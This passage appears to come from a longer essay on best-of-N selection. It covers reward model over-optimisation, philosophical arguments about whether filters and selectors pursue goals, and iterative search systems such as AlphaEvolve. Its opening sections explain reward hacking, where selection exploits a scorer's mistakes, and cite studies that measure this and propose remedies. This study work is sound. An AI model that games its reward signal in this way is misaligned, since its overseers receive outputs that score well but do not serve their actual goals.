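Repeating a trial averages out luck, but it doesn't correct a reward model that gives the same wrong score every time. With more candidates, the selector is more likely to pick an output the model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking when the selected outputs exploit the scorer's mistakes.

The standard early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its judgements, used the proxies to select among a language model's answers, and checked the winners against the gold model. With best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve

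gold score = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β), and is back where it started at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. They chose this formula from results with up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Changing the generator mattered less; with one five times as large, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The models are old, but later work still uses this experimental design.

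Some kinds of scoring error don't make the true score fall as selection increases. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. If noise accounts for half the variance in the proxy score, an answer with a proxy score 4 points above average has an expected true score only 2 points above average. The proxy overstates the gain, but more selection still raises the true score on average. Gao and colleagues inferred from the falling gold scores that their proxies had some other kind of error. The S and R example shows one possibility, in which the worse plan, R, also has a much noisier score than S.

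Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much pressure a given amount of training data can support. They find that the true gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer and K is the KL divergence allowed. In their theoretical model, each answer has an independent, normally distributed quality. An answer that appears in no comparison looks average to any selector, so the gain can't exceed that of picking the best answer that does appear. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected quality of the best one grows only with the square root of log M.

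In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. Selection pressure much beyond log M, where M is the number of comparisons, brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation. Doubling the useful pressure therefore requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to about a million.

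### How much selection an imperfect scorer can support

A scorer can be accurate on most answers and still fail badly when used to select among many. Suppose it scores every answer correctly except one worthless answer, which gets the top score of 1 instead of 0. The generator produces this answer once in a thousand draws, and no other answer scores as high. The scorer's average squared error is only 0.001, but the worthless answer is selected about 1% of the time with ten candidates and 63% of the time with 1,000.

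Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turned this into a general theory. They assume that the scorer has a small average squared error, ε², on the generator's ordinary answers. They also use a coverage number, C, which is small if the generator already gives a good comparison policy's answers fairly often. (Earlier sections used "coverage" in a different sense.) Best-of-N's shortfall in average true reward, compared with that policy, is at most about

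C/N + ε√N,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term falls as N grows because good answers are more likely to turn up. The second rises because the selector finds more of the scorer's mistakes.

They also prove that the rising term can reflect a real loss rather than a weakness in the proof. In some cases, best-of-N has a shortfall of about ε^(2/3) even with the best choice of N, while a better method could reduce it to about ε. If ε = 0.01, these shortfalls are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants. With a well-chosen N, best-of-N does match the best possible rate if there is no answer that the comparison policy gives vastly more often than the generator does.

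InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-N, limits how much more often any answer can appear than it would from the generator alone, however large N becomes. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose and then fell as N grew under best-of-N, but didn't show that decline under InferenceTimePessimism.

In a later paper, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that average true reward is often the wrong standard. In open-ended tasks such as conversation, people usually say which of two answers they prefer rather than scoring each one. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by win rate against the generator's own answers, and the scorer's error by how often it disagrees with the truth about which of two ordinary answers is better.

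On these assumptions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. In a talk called *When Best-of-N is Worse*, Block attributes the apparent conflict with the earlier theorem to the choice of objective. Win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as one loss each, so a rare answer with a very misleading score does limited damage. Average reward also counts the size of the loss. For the valve owner, the better objective depends on whether a plan that floods the building is much worse than one that leaves the valve shut.

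Reward hacking is still possible when success is measured by win rate, because the error term in Sriraman and Block's bound grows in proportion to N, the number of candidates. They stop the error term from growing with N by picking at random from the top-scoring 1/M of candidates instead of always taking the one with the highest score. The designer sets M based on how much the scorer can be trusted, and can then make N as large as the budget allows.

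The same rule helps with the lucky gamble. With many candidates, the top half of the trial scores consists of the lucky R trials, which are 10% of all trials, and S trials, which are the other 40%. A random pick from that half is S four times out of five and averages 4.4 when used again. Picking from the top tenth would always give R, which averages 2 when used again. The rule stops extra candidates from doing harm, but someone still has to know roughly how selective to be.

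### Which goal the pair pursues

These results are a problem for the view that a generator with a selector becomes an agent gradually. As N rises from 3 to 50 in the S and R example, selection pressure and trial scores rise, but the winner's average score on its next use halves. If agency means pursuing the owner's goal, it can't simply grow with selection pressure.

Signed MEG, a graded measure of goal-directedness, can detect the change. For the goal of a high average score on the next use, the pair's signed MEG is 0 at N = 1, 0.06 nats at N = 3, −0.05 at N = 10 and −0.66 at N = 50. By unsigned MEG, the pair would count as most goal-directed at N = 50, although it nearly always picks the worse plan there.

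The pair's peak in performance at three candidates isn't evidence of a threshold either, because it depends on the odds and scores in this example. With more trials per candidate, the peak comes at a larger N, and with error-free scoring there is no peak.

Someone who considers the pair an agent can reply that it pursues the score it is given, whether or not that score serves the pair's owner. On this view, the pair with fifty candidates is a capable agent with the wrong goal, and over-optimisation is evidence that it pursues that goal well. This reply works well for a fixed reward model, as it did for the frozen evaluator, because the pair gets a high score whenever it chooses an answer that the model rates highly.

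The reply is less convincing when the score comes from a single lucky trial, because choosing R doesn't bring about another 10. The pair reliably achieves only the goal "output a plan with a high score on record", which is an odd goal, and achieving it is little guide to what the plan will do next. The Outcome Pump has a better claim to be pursuing its score, because it keeps the future in which the score is high. Whether any filter can have a goal is a separate philosophical question, but if these filters do, the pair and the pump can select the same plan for the same lucky result while pursuing different goals.

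## The objection that a filter pursues nothing

A kitchen sieve separates fine flour from lumps without wanting fine flour. According to the filter objection, the valve pair is the same sort of thing. It has a supply of candidate plans and a rule for letting one through, and adding more candidates doesn't turn sorting into the pursuit of a goal. If that is right, the pair is the wrong kind of thing to be an agent, and increasing the number of candidates, N, can't make it one, either gradually or at a threshold.

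The best-developed arguments for this view come from philosophers who asked whether natural selection can give organs a purpose or animals a reason for what they do. Natural selection, like best-of-N, produces variants and keeps some of them. Applying these arguments to the valve pair shows which versions of the objection could be answered by adding candidates.

### Small balls and green balls

Selection may be unable to aim at anything. The philosopher Fodor makes this case in *Against Darwinism* with the example of frogs that snap at flies. Where nearly all small black dots in the air are flies, a frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at black dots catch the same meals and do equally well. Fodor argues that nothing in natural selection settles which habit it selected frogs *for*.

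A plant breeder doesn't have this problem. Fodor imagines a Granny who keeps the zinnias that will fetch the best price at market, which happen to be the ones with the most elaborate roots. She selects for price and not for roots, because she has price in mind. Natural selection has no mind, so Fodor thinks only a general law about which traits win could settle what it selects for. He doubts that there are such laws, since whether it helps to be big or green depends on everything else about the animal and its surroundings.

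Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies with a toy from an earlier book. The toy contains balls of three sizes and a stack of disks whose holes get smaller towards the bottom. The largest balls are red, the middle ones yellow and the smallest green. When someone shakes the toy, the green balls end up at the bottom. Sober calls this selection *of* green balls but selection *for* small size. Selection of a trait means only that things with the trait do better on average, while selection for it means that the trait causes them to do better. Size and colour go together perfectly in this toy, but only size determines whether a ball fits through a hole.

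Experiments can separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. To find out which helps an animal survive, Sober suggests muffling the noise in some animals and stopping the pumping in others. If two genes always occur together, a geneticist can disable one at a time. Although the experimenters have minds, the process they are studying doesn't need one for the experiment to produce an answer.

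The same test works on the valve pair. Suppose plan 7 is the only plan that works and also the only one on green paper. With fifty draws, plan 7 comes out 99.5% of the time. If we reprint plan 7 on white paper and plan 3 on green, plan 7 still comes out 99.5% of the time and the green plan only 0.06%, so the pair was selecting for plans that work, not for green ones.

Strictly, though, the pair selects for passing the test. If someone rebuilt only the blocked valve, the pair would still choose plans that open the test valve. Those plans also open the blocked valve only while the two valves match, much as selecting small balls also selects green ones when the small balls are green.

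Fodor partly concedes the case of the toy, saying in a note that the structure of its mechanism is enough to explain why it sorts by one property and not another, without any mind or general law. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, asks why mechanisms in nature couldn't do the same for natural selection. Even if the concession doesn't extend to frogs, it covers the valve pair, because anyone can read the selector's rule.

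But this reply shows only that there is a fact about what the pair selects for, not that the pair pursues anything. There is an equally definite fact about what the toy selects for, and the toy doesn't aim at anything. A process can respond to one property rather than another without caring about either. Fodor remarks that nobody believes in a "Granny Gravity" whose preferences explain how fast unsupported objects fall.

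Fodor points out that the toy would treat a single marble just as it treats a whole batch, whereas competition is central to Darwinian selection. Best-of-N does depend on competition, because a selector with only one candidate has to pass it on, while a sieve holds back a lump even when nothing else is in it. Adding a second candidate therefore introduces competition, and with it selection for working plans.

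Once the selector has two candidates to choose between, adding more changes how often a working plan comes out but not what the generator and selector, as a pair, select for. If selecting for a property is enough for having an aim, the pair has one from the second candidate onward; otherwise, adding more candidates won't give it one.

### What the survivor inherits

Even if selection has a definite target, that target may play no part in what the selected thing does. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued for this kind of separation in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). He was responding to a puzzle that Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, illustrates with raising an arm to turn on a computer. If events in the nervous system explain why the arm moved, the person's reasons seem to have nothing left to explain. Dretske's answer is that reasons can explain why the nervous system has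 the connections that make those events produce that movement.

Learning can create such connections. *Learning and Selection* (Kingsbury 2008) describes a pigeon in a box with a button that delivers food. The pigeon pecks at various things, occasionally hits the button by accident, and over time pecks it more and more. On Dretske's account, the inner state that registers the button comes to control the pecking *because* it registers the button, and pecking the button brings food. What the state indicates therefore helps explain the behaviour of this particular pigeon.

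Dretske thinks evolved reflexes are different. Some moths dodge when they hear a bat. Their ancestors survived by doing so, but each moth's genes connect its ears to its wings before it has met any bats, and would do so even if every bat had died the week before. The danger from bats explains why so many moths have this reflex, but not why any particular moth's nerves connect as they do.

Similarly, if a school class admits only good readers, the admission rule explains why everyone in the class reads well, but not why Sam, one of the pupils, does. Garson, a philosopher of biology, also doubts that natural selection explains why a particular zebra has stripes, although it does explain why zebras in general have them. Some philosophers think natural selection can explain the individual case too if competition is intense enough.

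The objection is very strong when applied to the plan that the valve pair outputs. Suppose a pair with one draw and a pair with fifty both output plan 7. The two plans list the same steps and will open the valve for the same mechanical reasons. The second plan was chosen over up to forty-nine others, but nothing in it reflects that. The goal of opening the valve doesn't guide what the plan does, and it wouldn't even if the plan had been chosen from a million draws.

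A defender should therefore look for the goal in the pair rather than in its output. The pair outputs a plan because the test result indicates that the plan opens the valve. This resembles the pigeon more than the moth, since a different result during the job would have produced a different output.

Unlike the pigeon, the pair retains nothing. The pigeon goes back to the button the next day, while the pair begins the next job with the same ten-sided die. The pair's rule, "keep a plan that worked", was also there from the start, like the moth's reflex. This second difference matters less than it seems, because evolution made food rewarding to the pigeon, and learning only changed what the pigeon does to get it. If a fixed standard of success rules out the pair, it rules out the pigeon too.

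The defender also can't derive the pair's goal from the purposes of its parts. Kingsbury imagines parts from other devices falling together by accident into something that opens cans. The blade is for cutting and the handle is for turning a cog, but the whole isn't for anything, because nobody designed it and no selection process produced it. Likewise, a die, a spare valve and a sorting mechanism might fall together by accident in a storeroom and output working plans as reliably as the original pair. By Kingsbury's standard, the accidental pair would have no function. Someone who judges agency by how a system works now, as the causal test does, would have to treat the two pairs alike.

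Raising N, the number of draws, helps with this objection only when N goes from one to two, because the test result then begins to affect the output. Further draws strengthen that effect, but they don't give the selected plan a goal.

### Hard rocks on a beach

Many philosophers of biology think that selection can give things a purpose in a weaker sense. According to the selected effects theory, a trait's function is whatever recent selection favoured it for. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping helped the owners of earlier hearts survive and reproduce. A heart that can't pump still has that function but fails to perform it. If the theory extended to best-of-N, the plan that the pair keeps would be for opening the valve in the same way that a heart is for pumping.

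Waves on a beach wear away the soft rocks first, so after a long time only hard ones remain. Hardness explains why they are still there, but Kingsbury denies that a rock's hardness is for resisting the waves, or for anything else. She distinguishes this one-off sorting from selection, which requires repeated cycles of copying in which some variants leave more copies than others.

By that standard, best-of-N only sorts, as a beach does. The generator draws fifty plans, and the selector sorts them and keeps one. Kingsbury proposes that one thing is a copy or descendant of another only if, among other conditions, the earlier one caused the later one to exist. The plans fail this condition because they are drawn independently. Similarly, red blood cells aren't descended from earlier red blood cells merely because the same bone marrow made them all.

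A gardener's trial and error comes closer to selection. In Kingsbury's example, a gardener finds that one variety of tomato does better than another, then that it does better still in more acidic soil, and finally that it thrives with added nutrients as well. Each hypothesis is a modified version of the one before. The valve pair never modifies a plan. Raising N only gives it more candidates to filter, whereas repeated rounds could add inheritance.

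In *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2016), Garson argues that a trait can gain a function without any copying, by helping its bearer last longer than others in a population. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks?* (Roloff 2023) discusses one of his examples, an octopus with two connections from a neuron that detects crabs. One makes it attack and the other makes it retreat. The octopus attacks a crab, the crab hurts it, and the pain weakens the attack connection. The other connection survives because it causes retreat, so Garson says that causing retreat is its function, even though neither connection has copied itself.

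The octopus closely resembles a valve pair with two candidates, so Garson's view is much more promising for the pair. He has trouble including the octopus without also including the rocks. He first proposed that the members of a population must affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Scattered rocks don't, since each erodes at its own rate. But in a pile, the hard rocks help grind down the soft ones.

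Garson then required members to interact with many others in the group, as measured by linkage, the share of possible interactions that actually occur. In a big pile, each rock touches only its neighbours, so linkage is low. Roloff replies that three rocks in a pile can all touch one another, which gives the maximum linkage of 1. Other critics use examples of rocks in a tumbler or crashing down a mountain. Garson now accepts that one of these critics, Peter Schulte, has shown that the theory needs a substantive revision.

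Candidates in best-of-N easily meet both of Garson's earlier conditions. They compete for a single place, so a pass by any one lowers the chances of all the others. Every pair of candidates are therefore rivals, and linkage is 1 whether there are two candidates (one pair) or fifty (1,225 pairs). If these conditions are enough, a plan that wins by passing the test gains a function at N = 2, and adding more candidates doesn't change that.

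Bourrat (2021), in *Function, persistence, and selection*, takes the opposite approach and accepts that the rocks' hardness has the function of resisting erosion, though a weak and uninteresting one. Bourrat holds that functions come in degrees and suggests measuring them by how much change selection has produced.

N matters most in this version of the debate. If function were measured by the rise in the share of working plans between the valve pair's draws and its outputs, it would grow smoothly with N, though the rise could never exceed 90 percentage points. A larger beach may contain a harder rock, but the waves won't build a better rock out of it. Bourrat also explains that sorting without multiplication stays uninteresting because useful changes can't spread and accumulate, so complex structures such as eyes have practically no chance of appearing.

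Roloff regards functions gained by lasting longer as marginal at best. Without reproduction, a trait can become more common only as other things disappear, and what survives is a whole individual with nearly all its properties. Suppose plan 7 includes a pointless instruction to tap the pipe twice. The pair keeps the tapping along with the steps that matter, so in Sober's terms there is selection of the tapping but not for it. Because the test is pass or fail, it doesn't favor plans without the tapping, however many candidates are added.

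As an alternative, Roloff uses an idea from the philosopher Ruth Millikan: a mechanism with a function can pass on a derived function to what it produces. Evolution gave brains mechanisms for strengthening successful connections, so the octopus's surviving connection can inherit a function from them without belonging to a population. Similarly, someone built the valve pair to find working plans, so the plan it outputs has the function of opening the valve. But a one-draw pair built for the same purpose would pass on the same function, even though it does no selecting. On this account, the function comes from the builder and doesn't depend on N.

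Having a function wouldn't make the generator and selector an agent either. A heart has a function if anything does, but it doesn't pursue the circulation of blood. Critics are right that outlasting rivals is too weak a test for having a function. Even if defenders of the pair won the argument about rocks, they would still be far from showing that the pair has a goal.

### Whose criterion is it?

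Even if the valve pair reliably steers towards working plans, a critic can still say that the goal belongs to the owner, who wanted the valve open and wrote the rule. Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini raise a similar objection to Sober's toy in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010), arguing that what a sorting machine sorts for depends on what its user has in mind. Someone sieving flour wants the small particles, while someone panning for gold wants the large ones.

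Sober accepts part of this. The toy sorts balls by size whatever anyone thinks, but whether it selects for small balls or large ones depends on which end people decide counts as winning. In natural selection, however, surviving and reproducing count as winning regardless of what anyone decides.

The valve pair's tests are just as neutral. Fifty draws produce, on average, five plans that worked and forty-five that failed. The owner wants a plan that worked, but someone writing a guide to common mistakes could use the same die and test valve to find one that failed. The selector's rule determines which kind is chosen, and changing one word of it reverses the result, as with the sabotaging selector in the discussion of MEG.

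Being easy to redirect doesn't show that a system has no goal, though. An apprentice will also do the opposite if told "keep it shut" instead of "open it". Whether the system applies the criterion itself matters more. Granny has to judge every zinnia, so the selecting stops if she goes home. If the valve owner fits a flow meter to the test valve and automates the rule, the generator and selector will keep choosing working plans without the owner, who supplied the criterion but no longer applies it.

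A goal can belong to someone who got it from somebody else, so the critic would be wrong to disqualify the pair solely because of where its criterion came from. That rule would also disqualify the apprentice, who didn't choose the goal of opening the valve and may not care about it, but is plainly trying to open it. People get many of their beliefs in the same way. In Kingsbury's example, a reader learns from a book that Paris is the capital of France without ever having considered another city, and the belief is still the reader's own.

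Trained and instructed AI systems would fail the critic's test as well. Developers choose the rewards used in reinforcement learning, and users give language models their tasks. If getting a goal from an outside source rules out agency, neither kind of system could be an agent, even if it made long plans, noticed when they failed and replaced them.

Animals are a harder case for the critic. Natural selection gave pigeons their drives, so those drives didn't come from another agent unless natural selection is itself an agent. But breeders have also selected pigeons for flying home. It would be strange if a wild pigeon could pursue the goal of getting home but a bird with the same brain and habits could not, just because a breeder had wanted it to fly home. Millikan's account of function doesn't make this distinction, since it uses a single definition for bodily organs, learned behaviour and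 artifacts.

A critic could accept all these consequences and still hold that artifacts only ever serve their makers' goals. That position is consistent, but it applies equally to an artifact that plans, so it is no longer an objection to filters in particular.

A better version of the objection concerns how much of the system uses the goal. The apprentice uses it both to think of plans and to check them. If none of the usual ten plans suits the blockage, the apprentice can look for an eleventh. If the test valve no longer matches the blocked one, the apprentice may notice and stop trusting it. In the valve pair, only the selector's rule is connected to the goal, and the die rolls the same way whether the owner wants the valve open or shut. The Outcome Pump is similar, since its user's wish affects which future it keeps but not which futures arise.

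This version allows for borrowed goals. A language model that reads the owner's request and proposes plans to suit it uses the goal to generate candidates even at N = 1, whereas the valve pair doesn't even at N = 1,000,000. Extra candidates only make the pair's output fit the owner's criterion more reliably. To bring the goal into candidate generation, a designer would have to replace the die with a generator that proposed different plans when the owner wanted the valve to stay shut.

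## Repeated rounds: feedback, inheritance and control

A second round is one way to bring the goal into candidate generation. If the generator builds new candidates from the first round's winner, its proposals depend on what the selector favoured. An owner who wanted the valve shut would get different second-round plans from one who wanted it open. Whether later candidates build on earlier winners might therefore matter more to agency than the number of candidates.

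### Selection and control

The AI researcher Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, divides optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try any of its options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one at the end. A control process gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to steer by its sensors on its single flight, and each turn affects which turns remain possible.

The valve pair can be a selection process because it has a spare valve to test plans on. Suppose the technician has to try plans on the blocked valve instead, and each failed plan has a 10% chance of breaking it for good. Each draw then opens the valve with probability 10% and breaks it with probability 9%, so even with unlimited draws the valve opens only 53% of the time. Never repeating a failed plan raises this to 65%. A fitter who recognises the blockage and names the right plan first succeeds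 every time, so extra candidates are a poor substitute for choosing well when a failed attempt can break the valve.

Selection gradually becomes control as each test takes more resources. If tests take almost none, a selector can check every option. If even one test takes more than the selector has, it must output an option untested, which Demski counts as pure control. An efficient search also contains a controller, because each test uses up some of the available resources and something has to decide what to test next.

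Demski's simplest example of selection is a filter, which has limited power because it runs only once. Natural selection is much more powerful because it repeats.

Demski doesn't say how much repetition would make an agent, but approaches the question through controllers. The examples run from bottle caps through thermostats, plants and guided missiles to chess programs. Plants rank above thermostats because they respond to their surroundings in more complicated ways, even though they don't search through options. Demski considers a chess program clearly "agent-like", since every move counts and the program searches for each one, but suspects that things become agent-like somewhere before chess programs on the list and doesn't say where.

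### One large round or ten small ones

In an earlier example, a generator drafted a ten-step valve plan, getting each step right half the time, and a selector kept the draft with the most correct steps. With one round of 100 drafts, the pair produces a fully correct plan 9.3% of the time.

Suppose the pair spreads the same 100 tests over ten rounds. It starts with ten random drafts and keeps the best, which has 7.4 correct steps on average. In each later round, the generator makes ten copies of the current plan and redraws one randomly chosen step in each. The selector replaces the current plan only if a copy scores higher.

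If the current plan has w wrong steps, a copy has a w/10 chance of redrawing one of them and then a 1/2 chance of getting it right. At least one of the ten copies is therefore an improvement with probability

1 − (1 − w/20)^10.

That is 65% when two steps are wrong and 40% when one is. Over all ten rounds, the chance of a fully correct plan is 95.5%. A single round would need about 3,200 drafts to reach the same chance.

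| Rounds | Candidates per round | Chance that all ten steps are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9% |
| 2 | 50 | 39% |
| 5 | 20 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 96% |
| 100 | 1 | 97% |

A single round succeeds only if one draft gets all ten steps right, but over several rounds the generator and selector keep the correct steps while working on the others. The number of candidates therefore no longer limits selection pressure in the same way. The best of 100 independent drafts has a KL divergence of at most 5.2 bits from the generator's own output, whereas ten rounds of ten drafts reach 9.6 bits out of a possible 10.

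The advantage depends on the score giving credit for partial success. If the score showed only whether the valve opened, a plan with nine correct steps would score no higher than one with none, and the chance of success would be at most 9.8% however the pair divided its 100 tests. Small edits can also fail to reach a better plan when two steps have to change together and changing either one alone makes the plan worse, because the pair will reject either change. A fresh draft might get both steps right by luck.

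### Building on earlier winners

The simplest kind of feedback passes earlier solutions back to the generator. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, define several versions. In best-of-N, every attempt has the same starting point. With "state reuse", the system stores its solutions and starts each new attempt from one of them, usually one that scored high. Evolutionary search typically also passes back notes or reasoning from earlier attempts. The generator doesn't change in any of these versions, so emptying the store would return it to where it began.

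*Review, Refine, Repeat* (Chakraborty, Pourreza and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of feedback with independent sampling. Its method, Iterative Agent Decoding, shows a model the best and worst responses so far and asks it to improve on the best and avoid the mistakes of the worst. In one test, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, turned rough sketches of web pages into HTML. Both methods selected responses by how closely the layout matched the intended page. A single response scored 17.9.

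| Responses generated | Best-of-N | Iterative Agent Decoding | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.45 | 24.78 | 3.33 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 25.97 | 1.95 |
| 6 | 25.75 | 26.75 | 1.00 |

Feedback helped most when there were few attempts. To test whether the gains came only from random variation, the researchers lowered the model's temperature, which makes repeated responses nearly identical. Best-of-N then stalled at about 21.9, while the iterative method still reached about 26. This shows that feedback can produce useful variation, though the comparison is unfair to best-of-N, which needs varied responses to choose from. The iterative method's lead also shrank when the scores were noisy or gave little detail. Its steps also have to run one after another.

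AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program-search system, repeats such a loop many times. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe each cycle:

1. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with other programs to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts them into a prompt, with scores and other feedback.
3. A language model proposes changes to the parent.
4. An automatic evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
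5. The program and its score go into the database.

AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting for 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time. To test the value of inheritance, Novikov and colleagues ran a version that gave the model the same initial program every time. That version did significantly worse on both problems they tried.

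The loop can select programs that are themselves search processes. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve mostly evolved programs that search for mathematical constructions, rather than the constructions themselves. Each program started from the best construction so far and had a fixed time to improve it. Programs selected early tended to be good at large improvements, and those selected later at fine adjustments. Unlike a valve plan, which is the same list of steps however many other plans it beat, a selected search program can generate and test options of its own.

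Other experiments suggest that elaborate inheritance often adds little. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave three methods a budget of $20 each on nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the nine. A method that showed the model a random set of earlier programs that had run successfully, regardless of score, matched or beat it on six. Restating one problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions improved the result far more than switching methods did. They ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so luck may explain some of the differences.

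Even when a loop runs for many rounds, its winner may inherit from only a few. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four evolutionary systems, each with 100 iterations, and traced each winner back through its parents to the starting program. The median chain had six steps on mathematical problems and four on competitive programming, so most of the search went into branches that the winner did not descend from. Although these loops had some memory, they often repeated themselves, and about 30% of the lines of code added during the runs were exact copies of lines that the system had deleted earlier.

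### Retraining the generator

Training can store past success in the generator. Suppose developers train the valve generator to imitate the outputs of a generator-selector pair that chooses between two candidates. If the imitation is perfect, the new generator proposes the working plan 19% of the time instead of 10%. Each further round squares the failure rate again. After six rounds, a single draw succeeds 99.9% of the time, as often as the best of 64 draws from the original generator.

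The developers could then remove the selector. Retraining has made the generator much better at reaching the old target but much worse at adapting. If a different plan becomes the one that works, the retrained generator proposes it about once in 7,600 draws, compared with once in ten for the original die.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested retraining a model on one hard problem at a time. Their system, TTT-Discover, trained an open-weight OpenAI model for 50 steps, on 512 of its own attempts per step, and kept the best of the 25,600 solutions. They compared it with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the original model. In a contest to write fast code for a graphics processor, TTT-Discover's program took 2,198 microseconds, the best independent attempt took 9,220, and the best human entry took 4,531.

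The gap was much smaller on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, where the aim is to prove as low a bound as possible. TTT-Discover reached 0.380876 and independent sampling 0.380906, and both beat AlphaEvolve's earlier 0.380924. TTT-Discover also builds on stored solutions, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of retraining.

More retraining can make performance worse. In the code-writing experiments of *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), performance peaked after one or two training steps and then declined. The paper attributes the difference from TTT-Discover to how informative the scores are. When most attempts earn informative scores, a model may quickly learn what it can, and further training may then narrow its range of answers too far. The experiments also used only 320 attempts, compared with TTT-Discover's 25,600.

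### Choosing what to try next

A loop can also use its results to decide what to test. Suppose each step in the ten-step valve plan has only two options. A system could test one draft and then switch each step in turn, keeping the switches that raise the score and undoing those that lower it. That takes 11 tests and always succeeds, whereas random edits over ten rounds take 100 tests and sometimes fail.

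TTT-Discover does something like this when it picks which stored solution to build on. Its rule ranks solutions higher if they have led to high scores, but adds a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The bonus keeps the search from building only on the current top-scoring solution.

In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) gave a language model more control over the search by letting it write and run its own experiments between formal evaluations. They compared this system with an otherwise identical one that couldn't run experiments, on twelve problems of finding an equation to fit data.

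| | With experiments | Without experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with accurate predictions outside the original data range | 12 | 8 |
| Problems with the true equation recovered, ignoring negligible extra terms | 11 | 6 |
| Formal evaluations | 316 | 3,988 |
| Cost | $6.54 | $12.12 |

One equation described population growth with a regular cycle, and the standard fitting method kept converging on the wrong frequency. The model wrote a script that tried many frequencies, then fixed the equation's frequency at the best one. Two of its three parallel searches found the exact equation in their first submission. The system without experiments had to submit trial frequencies one at a time, and one of its searches found the exact equation on the 107th submission.

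Peng and colleagues ran each method only once per problem. Their evaluation counts also exaggerate the saving, because they leave out the experiments, which are tests too. On two other tasks, packing items into bins and scheduling jobs, they ran each system five times with each of three language models. The system with experiments had better average final scores with every model, but it cost several times as much. On scheduling, the cheaper system scored better at small budgets.

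### The Tower of Generate and Test

Philosophers have also ranked systems by how they use the results of trial and error. Dennett (1994), in *The Role of Language in Intelligence*, imagines a tower with four floors:

- Darwinian creatures have fixed designs, and natural selection removes the ones that do badly.
- Skinnerian creatures try out actions and repeat those that bring rewards.
- Popperian creatures test possible actions internally first, so that a bad idea can fail without killing them.
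- Gregorian creatures also use tools that others have made, including words, and so benefit from discoveries they didn't make themselves.

The valve pair doesn't fit on any one floor. Like a Popperian creature, it tests a plan before anyone uses it on the real job. But Dennett's Popperian creatures test plans against information about the world that they carry inside them, while the pair uses a second valve. The pair also can't learn as a Skinnerian creature does, because it starts every job with the same die. If a language model replaced the die, the generator would have some of the Gregorian advantage, since it would draw on what people have written, but the pair still wouldn't learn from one job to the next. An AI system can therefore have features of a higher floor without those of a lower one.

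Animals seem more orderly, but the divisions between them are blurred too. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, adds "Humean" creatures, which learn that one event predicts another without trial and error, as Pavlov's dogs learned that a bell meant food. On current evidence, every animal known to learn by trial and error belongs to a group that can also learn in this simpler way. But many experiments don't clearly separate the two kinds of learning. An animal that repeats a rewarded action might have learned that the action brings food, or that the experience of performing it predicts food.

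Dennett accepts that there are intermediate cases. In *Comment to Clatterbuck* (2018), he describes the tower as a set of deliberately simplified landmarks on a gradual path. A rat can learn from a single bout of sickness to avoid a food with a particular smell. It learns without the many painful trials that a simple Skinnerian creature would need, but also without working out the consequences of eating the food. Dennett places this ability on "something like a continuum".

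### Selective and predictive optimisation

The 2026 essay *Optimisation* proposes a simpler division. Something may reliably achieve an outcome because predictions guide its behaviour, or because some process has selected behaviour that works. A hacker planning a way into a secure system is an example of predictive optimisation, and bacteria evolving resistance to an antibiotic are an example of selective optimisation. According to the essay, the products of selection needn't intend the outcomes they reach, and they tend to do badly in new situations.

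That warning applies to the plan the valve pair outputs, because the plan is useless once the valve needs a different one. It applies less well to the pair itself, which can test again and switch plans. The pair also becomes partly predictive if a reward model replaces the test valve, even with the same number of candidates and rounds.

The essay allows for mixtures, such as people breeding dogs, and says that every predictive optimiser originally came from selection. Commenters raised several difficulties:

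- Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts one network a little at a time. One commenter objected that it has no pool of competing candidates, so it isn't obviously selection. Another replied that the possible small adjustments could count as the candidates.
- Prediction may itself involve selection, since a predictor can consider several hypotheses and keep the one that fits best. One reply suggested that what defines a predictive optimiser is having beliefs about the outside world, whatever other parts it has.
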